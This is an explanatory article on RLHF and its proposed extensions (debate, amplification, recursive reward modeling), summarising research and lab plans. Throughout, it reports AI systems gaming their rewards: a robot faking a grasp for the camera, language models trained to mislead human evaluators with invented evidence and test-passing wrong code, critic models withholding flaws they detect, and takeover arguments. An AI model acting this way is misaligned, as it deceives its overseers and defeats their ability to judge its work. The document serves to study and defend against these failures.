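# Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as extensions of RLHF

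## How RLHF works, and where human judgment stops being enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to increase that reward, which is computed by a rule a programmer wrote. RLHF replaces this rule with a second model, fitted to the choices people make when they compare outputs. Developers of large language models use RLHF to turn a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives an example of base model output from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain and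 an executive order on faith-based organizations.

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are proposals for tasks that people cannot judge well without help. Commentators often describe them as a departure from RLHF, but whether they are depends on which parts of the RLHF loop they replace.

### The loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) uses the term RLHF only for methods that combine feedback collection, reward modeling and policy optimization. The policy is the model being trained. The evaluator is whoever judges its outputs, and the reward model predicts those judgments.

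The standard form of RLHF goes back to experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). In one experiment, a robot called Hopper learned to do backflips, which are easy to recognize but awkward to specify in code. The policy at first moves the robot at random. The software shows a person two clips of the robot's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and the person chooses the better one, calls a tie or declares the pair incomparable. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the policy so that its movements score higher with the reward model. The person compares some of the clips the new policy produces, and the process repeats.

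Christiano and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated robot, to do a backflip using 900 comparisons, which they supplied in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime, and that a reward function written by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Across all their experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the abstract in the conference proceedings gives the share as about 0.1%. The reward model scores the rest, which keeps the amount of human feedback practical.

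On eight simulated robotics tasks with a known reward, a policy trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more uneven. In Q*bert, the policy trained on real people's judgments never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

### From choices to a score

A person's choices are a list of wins and losses, while the policy needs a number to maximize. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, connects the two:

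P(a preferred to b) = exp r(a) / (exp r(a) + exp r(b))

Here r(a) is the score that the reward model gives to output a. If two outputs have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that the evaluator will prefer the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Chess ratings predict game results in the same way. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

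Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize −log P, summed over the choices people made. Suppose the model's score for a is two points higher than its score for b. The loss is 0.13 if the evaluator picks a and 2.13 if the evaluator picks b, in which case fitting moves the two scores closer together.

Christiano and colleagues accounted for slips by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring option from 88% to 84% for a gap of 2, and caps it at 95% for any gap. The assumption does not correct for bias. If evaluators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 73% of the time, the best fit scores the wrong answer one point higher, and nothing in the formula identifies this as an error.

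Comparisons also don't record how much better one output is than another. Casper and colleagues give an example in which evaluators always see action A as worth 1, but recognize action B as worth 10 in 40% of cases and judge it worthless in the other 60%. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the formula scores it about 0.4 higher than B, although B is worth several times as much on average.

A reward model can predict a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler can. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), two labelers who compared the same pair of summaries agreed 70.8% of the time, and a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with a labeler 69.7% of the time. However, the summaries came from a model that had not yet been trained against any reward model, and such training changes the outputs.

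### Training on the score

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the loop to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their labelers chose the best of four texts, which only adds terms to the denominator of the formula above. The policy then trained on this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the output, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave it. Averaged over outputs, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

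For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 and scaled r to a standard deviation of 1 over the original model's outputs. If training makes a summary e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the summary must score one standard deviation higher to offset it. In a 75-token summary (a token is a word or part of a word), raising each token's probability by only about 14% produces that 22,000-fold increase.

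The penalty keeps the text coherent, preserves some variety and holds the policy near the outputs the reward model was trained on. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models trained this way often end up producing nonsense. But it penalizes a move toward better summaries as much as a move toward summaries that merely score well.

The summarizers in this experiment were trained on 60,000 human labels and learned to copy. They copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

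Ziegler and colleagues consider two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. When they checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 and 29 were accurate, far more than for models that paraphrased. This makes copying look fairly sensible, but it doesn't explain why labelers preferred even the first three sentences of an article to a human-written summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The second explanation is that some labelers, they suspect, checked mainly for copying because it is quick to check, in which case the reward model learned that shortcut along with the labelers' judgment.

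### When the evaluator cannot tell

RLHF assumes that the evaluator can tell good outputs from bad ones. When the evaluator can't, training still raises the score, but the policy earns it by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking. The errors can arise because the reward model mispredicts the evaluator's judgment or because the judgment itself is wrong, and these two problems need different remedies.

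Errors in the reward model show up when the policy behaves in ways the comparisons did not cover. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons for the game Pong at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played endless identical volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training prevented this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the human evaluator. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. As a policy trained against a small model's score, its gold score first rose and then fell. With best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the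 reward model picks one, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d (A − B d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and A and B are constants that the authors fitted. The curve peaks at d = A/2B, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Under reinforcement learning, log d takes the place of the second d, and the score again rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty acted only like stopping early: it did not raise the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance, though the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

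*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this finding as the closest precedent for its own scaling laws and mentions a similar inverted U in training methods that use no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues' experiment treated the gold model as the truth, so it could not show what happens when the evaluator is wrong. Collecting more comparisons does not help in that case, because the new ones contain the same mistake. In the OpenAI post, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators, who saw a flat image, approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to show depth, which improved the evaluators' view without changing the learning algorithm.

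Such distinctions may not be possible for harder material. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

### An experiment on misled evaluators, and the dispute over it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the second kind of error in language models. The researchers chose two tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers to a question and argues for it. In the second, from the APPS benchmark, it writes a program.

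The policies were small models of 7 billion parameters, trained with three rewards. Two came from reward models for question answering, one trained on human verdicts on such arguments and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming there were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests.

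Two groups then judged outputs from before and after training: 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The "wrong but approved" column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong but approved |
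|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained models' output. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. Models trained on true correctness instead improved at the task and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with ten evaluators and a p-value of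 0.049.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the published code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found problems that limit what these numbers can support. During training, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 89% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the answer, so the policy could not learn to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward little except how an argument sounded.

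Chandna and colleagues then reran the setup with the general reward model. Under the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model (Llama 3.1) and revised the prompts, accuracy rose above 70%. With the newer model and prompts but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore accounts for most of the lost accuracy, while the newer model or the revised prompts removed the reward hacking.

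The critics did not repeat any of the human ratings or rerun the other two setups. They also accept that, in general, optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's team replied in the same write-up that it had deliberately limited the information available to the reward model, because real evaluators who are short of time cannot check a long article either. The team added that truncation is common in practice.

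That reply is partly convincing. The readers in the study did have the passage in front of them, and after training they still approved more wrong answers. So the experiment remains decent evidence of what happens when a policy trains against a judge who cannot check its claims. But it now provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF runs reach that state.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different measure. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). The benchmark results measure how often these kinds of language appeared, not how many readers formed a false belief.

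### Extension or break

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising a model on tasks that its overseers cannot judge well unaided. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a judge, whose verdict is the reward. In amplification, a person or weak expert answers a hard question by consulting copies of a model on easier subquestions. Recursive reward modeling (RRM) trains AI assistants by reward modeling, uses them to help people judge harder tasks, and repeats the process.

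Whether these methods still count as RLHF depends partly on how RLHF is defined, and existing definitions conflict. Casper and colleagues list debate and RRM among the ways to improve RLHF's feedback step, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal activations and weights, among the complements to RLHF. But they also call people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks a "fundamental" problem, meaning that overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. By that definition, a debate procedure would stop counting as RLHF once it fully overcame this problem, even if its training loop stayed the same.

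Whether a proposed method extends RLHF or breaks with it depends on where the reward comes from, which step of the training loop the method changes, and whether it relies on inspecting the model's outputs or its internals. An extension changes how the evaluator judges outputs but still uses that judgment as the reward. A method breaks with RLHF if it takes the training signal, or the evidence that the model is safe, from somewhere else.

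The white lines added to the robot's scene are a small example of extending RLHF, because they helped the person see better and the person's choices still trained the reward model. A proof checker that rewards valid proofs departs from RLHF because the training signal no longer comes from human judgment. A detector that checks a model's activations for signs of deception replaces human judgment as evidence of safety, even if the model was trained with plain RLHF.

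Some training setups are borderline cases of RLHF. Wen and colleagues' programming setup had no reward model, and no person judged outputs during training. The reward came from a pair of automatic tests, so on a strict reading the setup was not RLHF. But the researchers chose those tests to imitate how people check code, and the test results correlated with human judgments almost as well (0.59) as two people's judgments did with each other (0.63). Using an AI model in place of a human judge is also a borderline case, and whether it counts as RLHF depends on how far the model's judgments derive from human ones.

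## What the authors of RLHF said it was for

The researchers who developed RLHF did not expect people's unaided judgments to be enough for training very capable AI systems. Some of them were already considering ways to help evaluators when they ran the first experiments, and most of what they have written since treats debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as further steps in the same line of work. A few statements from 2022 and 2023 sound more like a break with human feedback, but most of these reject only feedback from people working without AI help.

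### A foundation for harder methods

Paul Christiano, first author of the paper on the Hopper and Atari experiments, explained in 2023 why he had worked on RLHF. By then OpenAI had used the method to train ChatGPT, and some safety researchers thought work on RLHF had done more harm than good.

Christiano said his basic view went back to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system (to get it to do what people want) was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to write down human values as a formula. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system that behaved well in training might later cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it.

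This is why amplification interested Christiano before RLHF was practical. Amplification requires a model to learn from expensive judgments, but most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought even plain human feedback was impractical, so they had little interest in problems that would come up only if it worked. He developed RLHF partly to make the more advanced methods possible and partly to persuade other people to work on them.

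On this view, the most important result of the 2017 experiments was how little feedback they needed, which suggested that more elaborate human judgment might be practical too. Christiano had considered using algorithm-generated feedback, which would have been enough to make this point. Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that feedback from people would be more compelling.

Christiano wanted a version of RLHF for language models by mid-2018 and a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later judged both schedules too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and, by Christiano's account, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team finished its first RLHF project, the GPT-2 experiments, in 2019.

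| Year | Work on RLHF | Work on helping the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Christiano begins writing about learning from human judgments | Christiano is already interested in amplification |
| 2017 | Experiments with simulated robots and Atari games | Irving joins OpenAI, hoping to move on to debate |
| 2018 | Irving's team starts work on language models | Papers propose debate, amplification and RRM |
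| 2019 | Experiments with GPT-2 | The GPT-2 paper cites all three proposals |
| 2022 | OpenAI uses RLHF as its main method for aligning its products | OpenAI trains models to write critiques for evaluators |

Researchers proposed debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling in 2018, a year before the GPT-2 results and four years before ChatGPT, so these methods can't have been a response to the faults of chatbots trained with RLHF.

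Christiano was writing from memory, however, and defending his own work. The introduction to the GPT-2 paper, which he and Irving wrote with Ziegler and five others, gives some evidence from the time. In a single sentence, they cite debate, amplification and RRM in arguing that natural language is especially important when an AI system has to communicate back to a person so that the person can give more accurate feedback. A language model can at least try to explain its answer, which a simulated robot cannot do for the person comparing clips of its movements.

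That sentence supports part of Christiano's account. It shows that in 2019 the team saw the three proposals as ways to improve the feedback a model learns from, and as one reason to move from robots to text. But the introduction does not describe RLHF as preparation for them, and it gives at least as much weight to another reason for the move, that people often express complicated values in words.

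### What Christiano thought the methods shared

Christiano described debate and recursive reward modeling as plausible approaches for mildly superhuman systems, and said that they build directly on RLHF. He singled out one ingredient, learning a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Both methods give the overseer more help but still train the policy on the overseer's judgment. Among the future work he was excited about, he listed feedback produced jointly by people and AI systems as an improvement to RLHF.

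He thought each RLHF project needed its own argument that it addresses an important failure, and he objected to treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment in general.

He also conceded that he had expected debate, and methods that break a question into parts, to start giving interesting results too early. He thought models the size of Curie, one of the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, would be enough, but the methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger. He considered this the basis of the best argument that his early work had made little difference. According to that argument, the follow-up methods did not work well even with GPT-3, so safety researchers could have left RLHF for someone else to develop and spent those years on ideas that suited smaller models.

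The concession weakens the claim that RLHF had to come as early as it did. It doesn't affect whether debate and RRM use the same training loop, because that doesn't depend on when they became useful.

The timing also matters because starting early may have done harm. One critic argued that RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success, and that the resulting investment brought advanced AI closer by roughly 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have produced a very similar product, and estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up AI by one to four weeks. Both made clear that their figures were guesses. But if RLHF was justified mainly as preparation for better oversight, even a small acceleration counts against it until that oversight arrives.

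### OpenAI's plan of August 2022

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over his team. Leike was the second author of the 2017 paper and had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and RRM. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described how the company planned to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.

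OpenAI planned to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models, and finally train models to do alignment research. RLHF was already the company's main method for aligning the language models it sold. People preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, to those of a model 100 times larger without such training. The fine-tuning had used about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power spent on pretraining GPT-3.

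Despite this success, the three authors did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI. A person could easily check most of the tasks that customers gave to OpenAI's models, but it is hard to find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. The authors warned that on such tasks a model might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. They still thought RLHF was worth perfecting because it was "a core building block" for RRM, debate and amplification, the proposals that excited them most. They said that most of their current work was based on RRM.

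They called the reliance on accurate human evaluation a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF and saw it as a reason to give evaluators AI assistants. Casper and colleagues also used the word "fundamental" a year later but, unlike them, concluded that a full solution would fall outside RLHF.

The third part of the plan also depends on human judgment. The authors believed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, particularly with AI assistance, so human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing AI systems' work. If that belief is wrong, the last stage of the plan has the same weakness as plain RLHF, in a field where mistakes could do especially serious harm. Their main evidence was limited to early results with AI assistants on other tasks, such as one that helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries.

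The authors acknowledged several other weaknesses. An assistant's biases could spread into the evaluations it helped with. The least capable model that could speed up alignment research might already be dangerous. The hardest parts of alignment might have little to do with the training signal, though they thought a good one would still be necessary. They wrote that OpenAI was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness (making models behave reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions). They saw assisted human judgment as necessary but left open whether it would be enough.

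### Two statements that sound like a break

Some of the strongest warnings about human feedback also date from 2022. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra examined "human feedback on diverse tasks", her name for training one powerful model on a wide range of difficult work, such as writing software and novels. She considered this the most straightforward route to AI that could transform the world, and argued that it would probably end with AI systems taking control from people.

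In the *Appendices* to the essay, published on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra expected a takeover even if developers tested for unwanted behavior and changed the training to remove it. She thought that if people avoided one, it would be because they had become worried enough about scaling up the baseline method to switch to another strategy.

Taken alone, this sounds like a call to abandon RLHF. However, her target was a baseline that mixed human feedback with automated rewards and had no special safeguards. A reply in the discussion of the essay made the distinction clearer. A reader had asked why people concerned with safety worked on RLHF at all, and the answer gave three reasons:

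- Human feedback is better than training only on automated rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems.
- Researchers need human feedback to work well before they can test debate, RRM and similar methods, which tend to build on it.
- It gives them a realistic baseline, so that they can tell whether a new method improves on it.

In the same reply, the writer advised safety researchers not to spend much more time refining "pure" human feedback. Asked what this covered, the writer named tricks for learning from fewer human judgments and further studies of RLHF without enhancements. But the writer gave OpenAI's work on models that write critiques as an example of a step toward debate. The advice was therefore to build on the unassisted version rather than refine it, which is compatible with a very pessimistic view of that version. The writer said that many of the people who developed human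 feedback, including Christiano, shared the essay's view that the unassisted version would probably lead to a takeover.

The second statement came from OpenAI itself in July 2023, when Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a new team that would receive 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its task was to find out within four years how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that methods such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI. They argued that because people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", and new scientific breakthroughs were necessary.

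The argument applies to any method in which a person must judge a superintelligent system's work without help. It does not apply in the same way to assisted judgment, and the team's plan began with using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. Leike confirmed this reading later that month in a podcast interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He repeated that RLHF would not scale, because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. If there were millions of AI researchers, no one could look at all their output, and evaluators would miss important bugs. But he called scalable oversight "a natural continuation" of RLHF and gave debate, RRM and amplification as typical examples.

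Leike thought human judgment would continue to guide training, and he described how an AI that does alignment research might learn to plan its work this way. A person would judge whether a proposed project seemed a better direction than anything they could have thought of, and the AI would be trained on that judgment. The developers would not wait years to see whether the project succeeded.

Other parts of the 2023 plan went beyond RLHF. The team wanted to understand how models generalize from tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they can't. No one would judge the model's work on the unsupervised tasks, with or without help, so the team would have to rely on good behavior carrying over from the supervised ones. The team also planned to search automatically for problems inside the trained model, whereas RLHF relies on judging outputs. A year earlier, OpenAI's plan had listed interpretability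 only as an area that needed more people.

Leike also limited the continuation to training an AI researcher of roughly human ability, which would then help align its successors. He expected a solution for superintelligence that people could really trust to look quite different from current methods, and hoped it might include formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a given property. Christiano similarly limited his claim to mildly superhuman systems, so neither of them said that helping people judge outputs would be enough at every level of ability.

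### From human raters to AI judges at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a more detailed account in 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call much the same set of methods "amplified oversight". The aim is for a person to give feedback as good as they would if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect.

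Shah and colleagues introduce the methods in order of difficulty, with each one addressing a problem with the one before. If a program can check an answer, no human needs to judge it. If it can't, people can demonstrate the desired behavior or, more easily, compare the model's outputs, which leads to RLHF. When the outputs become too difficult to compare, an AI system can write critiques for the human rater. When the rater can't tell whether a critique is right, another AI system can criticize the critique. They call debate "the natural extension" of this last step.

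That phrase refers to the move from critiques to debate, so it is slightly wrong to quote it as a description of RLHF. The sequence as a whole still supports calling the later methods extensions of RLHF, since each step after RLHF gives the rater more help with the same job. The connection is more direct for RRM, which the paper describes as using RLHF to train helpers on simpler problems and then using those helpers on harder ones.

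Their example is an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one properly, so collecting enough ratings for ordinary RLHF would cost far too much. If a second AI system is trained to find flaws, the lawyer only has to read the few lines it points to and decide whether they contain a flaw. The lawyer's judgment is still used to train the first system.

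Shah and colleagues preferred methods of this kind partly because they thought powerful AI might plausibly exist by 2030 and wanted safety measures that developers could easily add to existing training. A method that changes only what the evaluator sees meets this requirement well. Interpretability did not yet meet it, because they judged the field too young to provide the checks they wanted. Their preference doesn't show that assisted judgment would beat a completely different approach that had more time to mature.

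They also did not expect amplified oversight to be sufficient, because it addresses flaws in the reward, but a model may still pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. They added separate measures to address that problem and to limit the damage if training failed.

Shah and colleagues wrote that these methods generally keep humans involved in training, evaluation and monitoring so that human values continue to guide the system. They allowed that AI systems could imitate or take over some human judgments as people came to trust them, and did not specify what form human involvement would take.

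A later paper from the same laboratory, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), goes further in that direction by training a model through debate with no human judges. Five of the researchers, including Shah, had also worked on the 2025 account. The team started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with an AI model supplying the judgments, and added a critic that argues against each answer before a weaker AI model judges it. Debate again changes what the evaluator sees and leaves the rest of the loop in place.

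Kenton and colleagues thought RLAIF could become a dominant way of training language models on tasks without known answers, and that developers might naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. They compared debate with other remedies for reward hacking, including updating the reward model during training, as Christiano's team had done to deal with the endless volleys in Pong. They thought debate was more likely to keep working as models improve, because the critic and the policy are the same model, so they improve together.

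## Recursive reward modeling: AI assistants for the human evaluator

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) runs the RLHF loop several times, with each trained model helping people judge the next one. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) for tasks whose results a person cannot evaluate alone. Their examples include machine code, which is too technical for most people, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear only later.

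### The procedure

Leike and colleagues describe a series of policies, which they call agents: A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.

1. A₁ trains by ordinary RLHF on a task that is simple enough for a person to judge without help.
2. A₂ attempts a harder task. A₁ helps the person evaluate the results, for instance by summarizing them, supplying background information or solving a small problem that the person hands over.
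3. A reward model learns from these assisted judgments, and A₂ trains on its score.
4. A₂ helps the person evaluate A₃, and the process repeats.

Only the second step adds anything to RLHF. The person does a smaller share of the evaluation at each level and has to trust the assistants with more of the details. Leike and colleagues also thought that in practice it might be better to train all the agents together, possibly as copies of one model.

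RRM changes how people judge outputs, but they can still look inside the model as well, since the proposed kinds of help include interpreting the new agent's internals.

### Judging a novel

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. With ordinary RLHF, an evaluator would have to read two whole novels to make a single comparison.

RRM would first train an assistant on narrower tasks: summarizing the plot, checking spelling and grammar, describing how the characters develop, and assessing how well the prose flows. The evaluator would judge the assistant's work on each task, and RRM would train it on those judgments. The evaluator would then use the assistant's reports to help rate a new novel, and RRM would use that rating to train the model that writes the novels.

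Most educated people could do any of the assistant's jobs, given enough time. But no one can tell whether a plot summary is accurate without knowing the plot, and Leike and colleagues don't explain how the evaluator would check one. An obvious option is to train the assistant on short stories and hope that its skill at summarizing carries over to novels.

The assistant's jobs also have to cover everything the evaluator cares about. If no job includes checking for plagiarism, the novelist may learn to copy, as the GPT-2 summarizers did when their labelers' instructions didn't mention copying. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to propose a list of things to check and another to point out what the list omits.

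### What the procedure assumes

Leike and colleagues base their proposal on the assumptions that a reward model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. They add that the recursion works only if an assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. Otherwise, training the assistant would be as hard as the original problem.

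They acknowledge that evaluation isn't always easier, because checking a bare "yes" or "no" can take as much work as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again if the person also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation can also mislead. In the experiment on misled evaluators described earlier, readers approved many wrong answers that came with convincing arguments.

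The condition on assistants can fail too. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a proposal to solve climate change. Evaluating it may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, so breaking up the evaluation could lead back to the original problem.

Leike and colleagues support their assumption about evaluation with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They compare plain reward modeling to statements of the form

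∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ is true". The agent proposes an output x, and the person checks whether it is acceptable. With one assistant, the form becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". Here A₂ proposes x, A₁ responds with y, such as an objection, and the person decides whether x withstands it. Each further level adds another "there is" or "for every". Mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about in this way, which Leike and colleagues take as a sign that RRM could cover a very wide range of tasks.

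The analogy works only if A₁ finds a decisive objection whenever one exists and the person judges it correctly. Training guarantees neither.

### How errors could build up

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes at one level would cause larger mistakes at the next. In the novel-writing example, suppose evaluators prefer plot summaries that read smoothly, so the assistant learns to leave out contradictions. The evaluators then approve novels with contradictory plots, and the novelist learns that consistency doesn't matter. If people later use the novelist to help judge scripts for a long television series, it may overlook contradictions there too.

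A series of levels can be unreliable even if each level is reliable. If each level independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 77% for five levels and 60% for ten.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the same multiplication to a theoretical model where each AI system oversees a slightly stronger one. The researchers estimated the chance of success at each step from games between language models. For a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating of general ability, the estimated chance that every step succeeds ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI system to 51.7% in debate. Dividing the gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds more chances to fail. The researchers did not train any models through successive levels, so these figures depend on how well the games represent real oversight.

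Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that no failure can be corrected later. Leike and colleagues hoped training could dampen small mistakes, for example by using several assistants at once or teaching agents to look for errors. They thought that if errors stayed within a limit, one could argue by induction that the whole series was aligned, showing first that A₁ is aligned and then that whenever one agent is aligned, the next is too.

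### Helping people criticize summaries

Experiments have mostly tested the second step of the procedure, in which a model helps a person evaluate something. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

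The model learned to critique by imitating human-written critiques rather than through reward modeling. Labelers then wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could, either alone or with up to eight model critiques to choose from. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others, including a set with deliberately hidden flaws.

Assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54%, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

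Labelers could list more flaws with assistance by accepting false criticisms. The summaries with hidden flaws provide a check on this, because their writers knew what was wrong. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. The writers also judged the labelers' critiques, and considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid and 73% of the unassisted ones. Assistance therefore seems to have helped labelers find real flaws, though the largest increase was in minor ones.

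The task was also fairly easy. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes, which left little room for assistance to help. Saunders and colleagues warned that a good result here might not carry over to tasks that people find hard to evaluate.

### Flaws that a critic detects but does not describe

A critic is useful to an evaluator only if it describes the flaws it detects. Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model does this by comparing its ability to estimate the probability that a summary was flawed with its ability to write a critique of that summary.

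The researchers had the model write two summaries of the same text. They then picked the better one, first using the model's probability estimates and separately using its critiques, which people judged for validity and for the seriousness of the flaw described. If the estimates pick better summaries than the critiques do, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

The estimates were better than the critiques for picking summaries, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The estimates also did better on a logic task, but the critiques did better on reading comprehension and arithmetic addition. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not express as critiques.

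Some of the gap may arise because the model recognizes a labeler's writing style and has learned that this labeler's summaries tend to have flaws. That would improve its estimate without giving it a specific flaw to describe. But to the extent that the gap reflects real flaws, it limits what RRM can achieve with critiques, because an evaluator who isn't told about a flaw will keep rewarding it.

### Sandwiching

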